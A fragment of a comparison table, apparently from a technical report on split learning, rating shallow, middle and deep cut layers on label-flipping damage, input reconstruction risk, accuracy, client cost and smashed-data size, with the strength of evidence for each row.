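| Damage from label flipping | Possibly lower | Unclear | Possibly higher | Weak: inconsistent published results |
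| Reconstruction of inputs | Easiest | Harder | Hardest, but still possible | Strong for the direction, weak for any safe depth |
| Accuracy with a shared server and very uneven data, image networks | Lowest | Higher | Highest | Moderate: one study with repeated runs |
| Accuracy of fine-tuned language models | Highest | Similar or lower | Lowest | Moderate: one study of four models |
| Client computation and size of updates | Lowest | Higher | Highest | Certain: follows from the procedure |
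| Smashed data per example | Most in image networks | Less | Least | Strong, but no change with depth in language models |
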